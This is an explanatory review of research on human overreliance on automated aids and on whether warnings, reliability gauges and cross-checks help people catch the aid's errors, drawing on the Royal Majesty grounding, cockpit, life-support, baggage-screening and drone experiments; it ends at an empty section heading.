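# Do alternative warning cues reduce overreliance on automation, and what makes a cue effective?

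## What is overreliance on automation, and what counts as an alternative cue?

An automated aid is a system that detects things, gives advice or takes action in a task that a person could do, while the person stays responsible for the result. Examples include autopilots, scanners that highlight suspicious shapes in luggage, and programs that suggest a diagnosis. People overrely on an aid if they follow or trust it when checking it, or doing the task themselves, would give a better result. One possible remedy is an alternative cue, which is any information other than the aid's own output that can show a person the aid is wrong or has failed.

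The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had many such cues and still followed the aid. On the evening of 10 June 1995, the ship ran aground with 1,509 people on board, on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, and some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna separated enough to cut the satellite signal. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship drifted away from its track for more than thirty hours.

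At about 18:45 on the second day, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a shoal 17 miles to the west. Glare kept him from identifying it by eye, and the GPS position gave him no reason to worry. The second officer took over at 20:00. His lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights (radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see), and later blue and white water dead ahead, a sign of shallows. He acknowledged each report but took no action. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".

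The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, lists the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system first in its statement of probable cause. It also lists poor training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues that the ship was off course.

### Overreliance and its relatives

Many researchers call overreliance *misuse*. Its opposite, underreliance or *disuse*, is ignoring an aid when following it would give a better result. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, relates both terms to gains and losses. Rational people follow an aid when they stand to gain more by following it than by ignoring it, and ignore it when the reverse is true. By that standard, one bad outcome doesn't prove overreliance. Someone who follows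 an aid that is right 99 times in 100 makes no error of judgement if nothing suggests that this is the hundredth case, but the second officer had many signs of trouble.

*Automation bias* is a narrower idea. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term in the 1990s for using an aid's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In plainer words, the person takes the aid's answer as a shortcut and skips the search for information that would otherwise come first. (Their papers, like many since, call the aid's output an "automated cue". Here "cue" on its own always means an alternative cue.)

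Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) illustrate with cockpit examples in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when the aircraft drifts off its altitude, no alert sounds, and the pilot never compares the altimeter with the flight plan. A *commission error* is acting on wrong output despite contradictory evidence, as when a pilot follows an automated checklist and shuts down a healthy engine.

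*Complacency* means checking too rarely. An older definition that Dzindolet and colleagues quote describes a state of mind, a "low index of suspicion", but experimenters can't directly observe that, only how often somebody checks. Workload matters. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which people overrelied on an automated monitoring system when they had two other tasks to do by hand, but not when monitoring was their only job. Overreliance doesn't require a busy operator, though, since a 2017 review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues also found automation bias in single tasks, such as reading electrocardiograms with computer help.

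Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias, which is the most useful distinction for anyone designing a cue. In the weak form, people follow the aid without checking readily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the aid anyway. The second officer showed both. He did not check the ship's other radio-navigation receiver, which would have given him the true position, and he heard his lookouts' reports but trusted the GPS over them. A louder or brighter cue might help with the first failure, but it is much less obvious that it would help with the second, since he already had the information and it had not changed his mind.

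Both forms require that contrary evidence be available. If a pilot follows a wrong instruction and nothing available contradicts it, Jovchevski and colleagues would not call that automation bias. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Research on alternative cues covers people who don't use the contrary evidence they have, as well as people who have none until a designer supplies it.

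### Five kinds of alternative cue

Alternative cues fall into five kinds, and the *Royal Majesty* had examples of most of them.

1. Raw data are direct evidence about the task, which the aid has not interpreted. The red lights, the discoloured water and the missing buoy belong here.
2. A change in conditions can tell a person that the aid is now working where it is likelier to fail. A driver whose car steers by the lane markings gets such a cue when snow begins to cover them.
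3. A second system does the same job by other means. The ship carried Loran-C, which fixes a position from land-based radio stations and was accurate near that coast.
4. A continuous reliability or confidence display shows how far to trust the output at any moment. The GPS unit had a crude relative of one: after the signal failed, its small screen showed "SOL" and "DR" without interruption, to indicate that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning.
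5. A warning is a cue that somebody has added on purpose to make people check the aid or stop relying on it. The GPS unit chirped when it lost the signal, for one second in all, with a sound like a wristwatch alarm. It also had a switch for an external alarm, to which nobody had connected one.

The last two kinds of cue can come from the same device as the aid's output. For example, a GPS unit's output is the position, and a message about how good that position is counts as an alternative cue, even on the same screen. Cues also differ in timing. A continuous cue, such as a reliability gauge, is always displayed, while a triggered cue appears only when a set condition is met, such as when a person seems to be overrelying on the aid.

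A cue is useful only if it can differ from what the aid shows when the aid fails, so some apparent cross-checks are not alternative cues. The master of the *Royal Majesty* came to the bridge repeatedly that evening and checked the ship's progress. He looked at the fixes on the chart, which his officers had plotted from the GPS, and at the map on the radar display, which showed the ship on its intended track because the bridge system took its position from the GPS. He also asked about the buoys, and his officers answered based on what the GPS had led them to expect. All of these checks would have given the same result whether the GPS was right or wrong.

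A cue that can disagree with the automation helps only if the person notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. All the watch officers testified that they never saw "SOL" and "DR" on the screen, though they knew what the letters meant. The second officer noticed the red lights but did not look on the chart for their source, and he explained away the buoy's absence as a radar fault. The chief officer testified that he compared Loran-C with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the GPS error of at least 15 miles at the grounding a few hours later, when Loran-C showed the ship's actual position.

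Operators must also do more than notice an error. *Understanding human management of automation errors*, a systematic review by McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), divides the work into detecting an error, understanding it and correcting it. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had about five minutes to do all three. The second officer first became alarmed at 22:20, when the ship veered unexpectedly. He tried to correct the fault by switching to manual steering before he knew why the ship had veered. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar at a longer range, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away, went to the chart and ordered hard right rudder. The ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

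According to McBride and colleagues, this process is helped or hindered by characteristics of the automation, the person and the task, and by variables that emerge in use. They focus on the variables that design and training can change. A cue is one of these. It first affects detection, but a cue that also indicates what has failed or what to do next can shorten the later stages. The ship's crew would have had ample time for those stages if anyone had detected the fault on the first afternoon.

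### How researchers measure overreliance

To measure overreliance, an experimenter needs many decisions, rather than the single bad outcome an accident investigator works from, and must know which ones the aid got wrong. In one of the soldier-detection studies that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, for example, participants looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, for about three quarters of a second each. Roughly half the photographs contained a soldier in some degree of camouflage. After each one, a "contrast detector" displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. Participants then gave their own answer, with no time limit, and rated their confidence in it. The detector was right 60, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

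Participants erred an estimated 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. These estimates come from signal detection theory, a method for separating skill from guessing habits, rather than from a count of mistakes. Dzindolet and colleagues use the first figure to measure misuse and the second to measure disuse, and conclude that participants misused the detector more than they disused it.

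The gap between 27 and 13 shows that the detector influenced people, but not that it influenced them too much. A sensible person who gave a good detector some weight would also err more often when it was wrong. The participants were also far from copying it blindly, which would have meant erring on all of its wrong verdicts and none of its right ones. A more telling result is that Dzindolet and colleagues found no sign that people relied more on the more accurate detectors, since the same level of reliance can't be right for both a 60% detector and a 90% one.

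The rates can also mislead readers about where most mistakes occur. A detector that is right 90% of the time errs on 20 slides in 200. If the overall rates hold for that group, people make about 5 errors on those 20 slides and about 23 on the 180 where the detector was right. With the 60% detector, they make about 22 errors on the slides it got wrong and about 16 on the slides it got right.

In a second set of studies, participants answered first and then saw the detector's answer. At the end, they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly drawn slides, and had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Among those who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. Participants had initially expected the detector to do better than a person. In one comparison, people who expected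 help from the detector predicted about 14 errors in 200 slides, while those who expected help from a previous participant predicted about 46. When participants explained why they had relied on themselves, nearly a quarter in one experiment wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves, and some felt they should earn the coupons by their own work.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing, arguing that an answer replaces the person's own search when it arrives first but not when it arrives afterwards. They may well be right, but they call the evidence indirect, and the studies also differ in the task. In the first, participants judged each slide, with the detector's verdict as one input, while in the second they made a single all-or-nothing choice about pay.

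The two sets show more firmly that similar people with a similar aid can err in either direction, so a test of any cue has to count both kinds of error. Suppose an aid is right on 90 decisions in 100, and a person working alone is right on 75. Someone who always follows the aid makes 10 errors, all from overreliance. If a warning is so alarming that the person ignores the aid altogether, errors on the 10 decisions where the aid is wrong drop to two or three. An experimenter who looked only at those decisions would report a great success, even though total errors had risen from 10 to 25.

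In a recent experiment, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants chose between two manoeuvres with advice from an aid. They followed the advice on 75.3% of the trials where it was right and 56.6% of those where it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still accepted more than half of the bad advice and rejected about a quarter of the good. A cue is effective if it widens the gap between these two rates, whereas a cue that lowers both by the same amount has only made people more suspicious.

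Many aids give alarms instead of advice, and research on them uses its own terms for the same two-sided problem. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance on silence* means not acting while the alarm is silent, which the alarm literature just calls "reliance". A person can do too much of one and too little of the other, for example by ignoring a smoke alarm that often goes off when they make toast, but trusting that there is no fire when it is silent.

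Each has a matching measure of how trustworthy the alarm is. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true, so an alarm that is right 8 of the 10 times it sounds has a PPV of 0.8. The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of silences that are correct.

*Sensitivity*, written *d′*, measures how well a person or system tells signal from noise, regardless of any bias towards one answer. The formula is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives 0, and a detector that catches 84% of signals and raises false alarms on 16% of the other cases scores about 2. Someone who grows more cautious and reports fewer soldiers, both when one is present and when none is, can keep the same *d′*.

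The alarm threshold that works best for an automated aid alone may not be the best one for the aid and a person working together. Dzindolet and colleagues cite Sorkin and Woods, who found this in a 1985 analysis of a monitoring task.

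## Do people notice that automation is wrong when the evidence is already on display?

People often don't notice that automation is wrong, even when the evidence is on display. Researchers have repeatedly given people an aid that fails and made the evidence against it available without pointing it out. Many participants never looked at the evidence. Others looked but still didn't take it in, which is a harder problem for cue designers.

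### An engine fire that only one message reported

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, where screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights with chances to make both omission and commission errors. During the flights, a message reported an engine fire that no other indicator supported. Pilots shut the engine down and later explained that several other indicators had confirmed the fire, though none of those indicators had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this a "phantom memory" and reports that it happened again in a 2001 study, but doesn't say how many pilots had one.

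A real engine fire produces several signs at once, so the missing signs were evidence against the message. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* had the same kind of evidence when he couldn't find his buoy. Missing signs are easy to overlook, and Mosier suspects that experience can make them even easier to overlook, because practised pilots tend to see what they expect to see. But by the time anyone asked the pilots, they also had a shutdown to justify, so their false memories don't prove that they misread the panel before they acted.

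Pilots can also disregard evidence they can feel. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder in which an aid identified whether ice had formed on the wings or the tail. Pilots made better decisions with a correct aid than with no aid, but worse decisions with a wrong one, mainly because they followed it even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. A wrong aid did more harm when it also recommended what to do.

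Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots more careful by holding some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had held them accountable, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Mosier takes this as a sign that accountability encourages analytical checking. But careful pilots may equally be more likely to feel accountable, since the researchers found this pattern afterwards and did not produce it experimentally.

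### Perfect gauges beside an imperfect aid

People miss things without automation too, so measuring an aid's effect requires a comparison group without one. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka gave 40 undergraduates an aid and another 40 none. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. The 100 such events were spread over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

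The aid displayed a message when an event needed a response, and named the response. Skitka told the students that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid displayed nothing for six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. (Skitka's discussion reports 65% accuracy for the aided group on these events, but a mean of 2.44 misses gives 59%.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

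Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as cause for alarm about modern cockpits and their "seductively comforting displays". But the volunteers were students with a few minutes' practice, and those with the aid did better overall, giving 88.7 correct responses in 100, against 83.7 in the other group. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 that it got wrong.

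The students estimated that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%, and all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. That feeling correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and at 0.66 with commission errors.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several ways of getting people to use the gauges. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Neither the prompt, nor a second crew member, nor telling students in training that they must verify instructions made a difference. Only explaining omission and commission errors helped, and it reduced only commission errors. Students who received the explanation followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared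 with 3.84 after ordinary training. The prompt's failure isn't very surprising, because it appeared beside right and wrong instructions alike and so gave no hint about which ones to check.

Skitka also used written scenarios, so participants did not have to look for the evidence. Seventy students read about an airliner whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each of the scenario's 18 versions stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. The students mostly chose the more reliable source and, on average, did not favor the computer. A similar scenario about a car gave the same average result.

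Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources, not because they check and then discount what they find. That conclusion seems premature, because a person in a cockpit might look at a gauge without registering what it shows. The scenarios couldn't reveal this, since they stated the contradiction in a sentence and readers had no joystick to operate and no time limit. In the gauge task, nobody recorded where the students were looking.

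### Looking without taking in

Manzey's group in Berlin used a task that does record what people open. Their program, AutoCAMS, simulates a space capsule's life-support system, which runs by itself until a fault upsets the oxygen or nitrogen supply. An alarm then comes on, and the operator has to find the cause and order the matching repair. Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. The program logs every click, including those made before the operator accepts a diagnosis. For most faults, two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute the diagnosis.

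The participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

In the first of two experiments, 56 engineering students spent four and a half hours learning the system and passed a test on its faults. The next day, 42 of them worked with an aid that displayed a diagnosis with each alarm, and 14 worked without one. The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid wasn't perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the next one wrong.

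Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault wasn't especially hard to diagnose. The result didn't depend significantly on whether the aid only diagnosed faults, also listed the right actions, or carried them out itself.

According to the click logs, only 7 of these 18 students had skipped a reading they needed. The other 11 had opened everything necessary to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who followed the aid moved through the readings at their usual speed.

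Manzey and colleagues compare this with inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see what they are looking straight at. The logs alone can't show whether this happened to the students, since a student who understood the readings but trusted the aid more might also have moved on quickly. So in the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been.

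Of 88 students, 11 followed the wrong diagnosis:

| What the student had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Left out at least one necessary reading | 6 |
| Opened every necessary reading but could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Opened every necessary reading, reported them correctly and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. A normal flow would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, so these students, like the pilots with their engine fire, remembered evidence that agreed with the automation. Poor memory in general is an unlikely explanation, because only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked.

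These four students fit neither the weak nor the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, because they had checked the flow reading but didn't know it contradicted the diagnosis. Making the reading easier to access wouldn't have helped them, since they had already opened it, and neither would arguing that it was trustworthy. They needed something to make them compare the reading with the diagnosis.

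Four people is a small number, but there is related evidence from professionals. Manzey and colleagues cite an eye-tracking simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator for the autopilot's current mode and still got the mode wrong. Where a designer places a display affects whether people look at it, but they can look at it and still not take in what it shows.

How often people look at the evidence without taking it in seems to vary widely, so designers can't plan around a fixed proportion. In two earlier studies by Manzey, Bahner and others that used a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it properly, and only a minority of those who had opened all the information made the error.

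People can notice a conflict, and most of the students in Manzey's experiments did. Mosier describes a 2007 study in which pilots who saw contradictory indicators took longer to make a diagnosis and opened and rechecked more information. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made worse diagnoses. In an emergency, people may not have enough time to resolve a contradiction.

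### Can the aid's own mistakes serve as a cue?

An aid that visibly fails gives people a reason to check it next time. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault for half of the students. Anyone who accepted that diagnosis soon found out it was wrong, because the alarm stays red after a wrong repair. The aid then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before the final failure.

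Of the 44 students who had seen the early failure, 2 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't. The early failure also made students check more thoroughly in between. Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't. Trust dropped sharply after the failure and took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the extra checking continued even as trust returned. In the earlier studies with Bahner, participants who had never encountered a failure, for example in training, were also more likely to accept a diagnosis without verifying it.

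All of these students had heard that the aid could fail, but experiencing one failure had an effect that the instruction alone had not. The session took a few hours, so it is unclear whether the effect would last for months in a real control room.

Whether people notice a mistake might also depend on what kind it is. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2020) asked 120 psychology students to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of cabin baggage. An aid put a red frame around any object it classed as a weapon. For half of the students, its false alarms marked objects shaped like weapons, such as a gun-like part of a suitcase's roller. For the other half, they marked objects that didn't look like weapons, such as a plastic box.

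Students did better when the false alarms were absurd. Their sensitivity, *d′*, was 2.57, against 2.14 with plausible false alarms. They also complied with fewer alarms, 70% against 79%. (The paper's abstract gives the compliance result the wrong way round.)

The better explanation is that a framed plastic box is easy to dismiss, not that absurd mistakes made students suspicious of the aid. Students in the two groups trusted the aid equally and relied on its silence to much the same extent. The average *d′* and response bias imply that students wrongly reported a weapon in roughly 20% of harmless bags when the false alarms were plausible and 7% when they were absurd, while their detection of real weapons fell only from about 90% to about 87%. So the absurdity of an alarm mostly helped students reject that alarm, and did little to make them doubt the others.

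As detection software improves, its remaining false alarms may therefore look more like real targets and so become harder for people to reject. Chavaillaz and colleagues also gave half of the students an explanation of why the aid might mistake a harmless object for a weapon. The explanation didn't improve detection, and it slowed their answers when a weapon was present.

A simpler aid can also expose the failure of a more advanced one, as long as the simpler aid keeps working. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested this with 192 people in simulated air traffic control. The simpler aid highlighted pairs of aircraft heading for a conflict or a near miss and left the person to separate them. The advanced aid resolved conflicts itself. Each participant experienced only one failure.

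The baseline was a group with only the advanced aid, which failed. The other groups compare with it as follows:

| Aids provided | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Advanced aid only | 8 points lower |
| Both | Both aids | 15 points higher |
| Simpler aid only | Simpler aid | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, people also detected the advanced aid's failure 23.6 seconds faster than the baseline group. But when both aids failed, people did worse than those who had never had highlighting, even though the aircraft were on the screen in every condition. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants had come to rely on the highlights to direct their attention, so an aircraft without a highlight looked safe.

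The simpler aid wasn't worse in every respect. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that people using a simpler aid were faster to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed than people using a more advanced one. Still, anyone who adds a second system as a cross-check should ask whether a single fault could disable both. If it could, the cross-check may leave people worse off when that fault occurs.

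### Is it sensible not to check?

Some of this behaviour may be a reasonable use of limited time. Suppose that an aid is wrong with probability *p*, that following it when it is wrong costs *L*, and that a check costs *c* and always reveals the error. Checking is worthwhile only if

*p* × *L* > *c*.

If an aid is wrong once in 20 times, and an error is ten times as bad as the effort of a check, then checking isn't worth the effort. The best policy is never to check, even though the person will then follow the aid every time it is wrong.

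Several of the results fit this account. Students in Manzey's first experiment gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening most of the essential ones. They also checked less when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for simple faults and 91.1% for the most complex. The baggage screeners complied with 82% of alarms from a reliable aid and 67% from a less reliable one. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) has a weaker result in the same direction. Among participants given the more transparent advice, those with the more reliable aid were somewhat worse at rejecting its wrong advice, though the overall effect of reliability was not significant.

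The account fits the results from Skitka's gauges much less well. If the aided students had been saving effort, the savings should have shown up in their tracking or their ratings of the task. But they tracked the target no better than students without an aid, and they rated the task as equally difficult and effortful. The students without an aid responded to 97% of the critical events while doing the same tracking, so watching the gauges can't have taken much effort. The aided students also believed that the aid failed nearly one time in five, which should have made them check more than its real record warranted. Their one good excuse is that they had little at stake, since they were taking part for course credit, and almost any effort looks wasteful when *L* is small.

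The 11 students in Berlin who opened every necessary reading are a different problem, because they had already taken the steps needed to check. Effort could still explain their behavior if opening a reading takes less effort than thinking about it. They may have clicked because they were instructed to, but given the readings little thought because the aid had always been right. That is plausible, but it implies that people should grow less attentive as the run of correct diagnoses gets longer. In the second experiment, among students who had seen no early failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and 3 of 22 did so after 20. The difference isn't significant, and it is in the opposite direction from that prediction.

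Some people remembered evidence that did not exist. Three students reported a normal nitrogen flow, and pilots described signs of a fire that had never appeared on their panel. Saving effort also can't explain these memories, because someone who sensibly decided not to read a dial should say afterwards that they don't know what it showed.

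## Does adding a warning make people rely less on failing automation?

A warning can make people rely less on failing automation, but in one online experiment only one of four warnings clearly did. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested them on people who already had a gauge showing that their aid had become unreliable. Most people who had only the gauge kept using the aid.

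### Flying a drone into a storm

In a web browser, the participants flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, a message appeared and they chose Auto or Manual. If they chose Auto, the drone displayed its verdict for three seconds beside a photograph of the road. If they chose Manual, they looked at the photograph and gave the verdict themselves. Nobody told them afterwards whether a verdict was right. Okamura and Yamada expected an inspection to take about 10 seconds on Auto and 15 on Manual.

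Participants read in the instructions that people get about 75% of inspections right by hand, and that the drone was very reliable but could vary with the weather. The weather was fine for the first six checkpoints of the main flight, and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then thunder started, the screen went dark, and the drone's accuracy dropped to 50%, no better than chance. The gauge in the corner of the screen showed the drop. People who inspected by hand during the storm were right 86% of the time, so the best policy was to stop using Auto altogether. Everyone therefore had both a change in conditions and a continuous reliability gauge as alternative cues before any warning appeared.

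Okamura and Yamada wanted to warn only people who were over-trusting the drone, and to detect this without interrupting them to ask. Let *a* be the aid's true success rate and *m* the person's, and let *a′* and *m′* be what the person believes these rates to be. Over-trust then means that

*a′* > *m′* and *m* > *a*.

In words, the person thinks the aid is better at the task when the person is actually better. An observer can't see this belief but can infer it from the choice of Auto, assuming that people choose whichever option they expect to do better. Determining which is actually better requires estimates of both success rates. Here the experimenters controlled the drone's accuracy and assumed that people would beat it in the storm but not in fine weather.

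The program applied the definition in three steps:

1. After each choice, it checked whether the participant had chosen Auto while a person would do better than the drone. If so, it flagged the checkpoint.
2. It looked back at the previous two checkpoints to see whether it had flagged at least one of them as well.
3. If it had, it presented a warning right after the participant pressed the button.

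A single use of Auto in the storm therefore never triggered a warning, but two uses within three checkpoints did. Anyone who switched to Manual permanently got no more warnings.

Four groups each got a different triggered cue: a red warning sign shaped like an upside-down triangle, a tone that fell from 400 to 250 hertz, a speech balloon with the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea", or a drone with cartoon eyes. The three visible cues appeared near the Auto button for two seconds. A fifth group had only the gauge and the weather.

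| Triggered cue | People | Inspected by hand, fine weather | Inspected by hand, storm | *d′*, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red sign | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Sentence | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon face | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

All four groups with a warning inspected significantly more by hand in the storm than in fine weather, while the group without one did not. Okamura and Yamada take this as support for triggered warnings in general. But the storm also gave every group thunder and a falling gauge, so it is fairer to compare the groups during the storm. There, only the group shown the sentence differed reliably from the group with no warning, both in manual inspections and in *d′*. The sign group's 15-point lead could easily be chance in groups this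 small, and Okamura and Yamada concede that a conspicuous warning wasn't enough for some participants.

The sentence group also triggered fewer warnings as the storm went on. The share who triggered one fell from 48% at the ninth checkpoint to 7% at the fifteenth, while in the cartoon-face group it rose from 53% to 63%.

Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, although the sentence group's average was 12 points above that of the group with no warning. That gap is about what the switch to manual inspection should produce. Someone who inspects a share *s* of checkpoints by hand and leaves the rest to the drone should be right on

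0.86*s* + 0.50(1 − *s*)

of them. This gives 58% for the group without a warning and 73% for the sentence group, close to the 60% and 72% they achieved. The benefit is probably real, but with six storm checkpoints per person the accuracy scores were too noisy to confirm it. Even with the sentence, people left more than a third of their inspections to a drone that was practically guessing.

### Did the sentence change trust or only behaviour?

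The table excludes 78 of the 194 people who started, because they accidentally steered the drone away from the checkpoints and ran out of time. If the five groups started out equal in size, each had about 39 people, so the sentence group kept roughly three quarters of its members and the sign group fewer than half. The people who remained in each group may therefore not have been comparable, though all the groups inspected by hand about equally often in fine weather, which is somewhat reassuring.

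The sentence differed from the other warnings in content as well as form. It referred to the choice the person had just made, whereas a red triangle could refer to the storm, the battery or a fault in the drone. Okamura and Yamada suspect the sentence worked because it included the word "choice". They may be right, but without testing a vaguer sentence, such as "Please be careful", they can't rule out that words simply work better than pictures and sounds.

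The scores don't show whether participants changed their opinion of the drone or simply followed the warning. The program told them that a choice might not be a good idea only when inspecting by hand was better, so participants who pressed the other button next time just because of the warning would have scored the same as those who had reassessed the drone.

This problem affects much of the research on trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two are different. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 publications and concluded that weak measurement often limits what researchers can say about an intervention. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) shows that people's reported beliefs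 about an AI can change while their reliance on it stays the same. In the drone study, reliance changed, but we don't know whether participants' beliefs about the drone did. Okamura and Yamada could have asked participants how often they thought the drone was right, or given some of them false warnings to see whether they obeyed those too.

Okamura and Yamada's follow-up study, *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020), provides some indirect evidence. In it, 70 people flew a drone through weather that changed twice, with eight checkpoints in each stretch. The only warning was the sentence, which could now also appear when people inspected by hand even though the drone would have done better. The drone was right 88% of the time in fine weather and 50% in a storm.

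| Order of the weather | Sentence | People | By hand, first stretch | By hand, second stretch | By hand, third stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, storm, fine | No | 17 | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Fine, storm, fine | Yes | 18 | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, fine, storm | No | 21 | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, fine, storm | Yes | 14 | 45% | 22% | 71% |

When the flight began in fine weather, participants who were shown the sentence switched to manual inspection for the storm and back to Auto afterwards, while those who weren't shown it hardly changed. The switch back is the best sign that people did more than obey the sentence. *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, a doctoral thesis (Okamura, 2020), reports that after the storm the sentence appeared at 19% of inspections from the third to the fifth checkpoint and 11% from the sixth to the eighth. Most people had gone back to Auto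 and needed no prompt to stay there.

The results were less encouraging for flights that began in a storm. In the first storm, people given the sentence inspected by hand no more often than people without it. By the second storm, those without it were inspecting by hand 63% of the time, which Okamura and Yamada attribute to 16 checkpoints of practice. The sentence may mainly speed up learning that would happen anyway, which is still valuable if an early mistake would be serious.

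Their statistical tests don't settle the matter, because they compare each group with itself in different weather, not the groups with and without the sentence in the same weather. The effect on performance is also uncertain. For the storm that followed fine weather, the conference paper gives *d′* as 1.29 with the sentence and 1.02 without it. Okamura's thesis gives 1.25 and 1.12 for the same groups, less than half the difference.

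In the thesis's third experiment, 32 people flew the drone along a 10-kilometre course and could take over from its autopilot at any moment. This time people relied on the autopilot too little. Without warnings, they steered by hand 67% of the time in fine weather, when the autopilot was better than they were. Their drones strayed 3.51 metres from the centre line on average, compared with 2.72 metres for the autopilot alone. With a written warning, people steered by hand 51% of the time in fine weather, and their average error over the whole course was 2.39 metres. The difference in error between the two groups fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06).

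Okamura calls the effect milder than before and suspects that reading a message while steering is difficult. Four in ten participants said they had taken over when the drone seemed about to leave the course, so they were watching the drone's behavior and giving the gauge less weight.

### Why did a continuous display help pilots?

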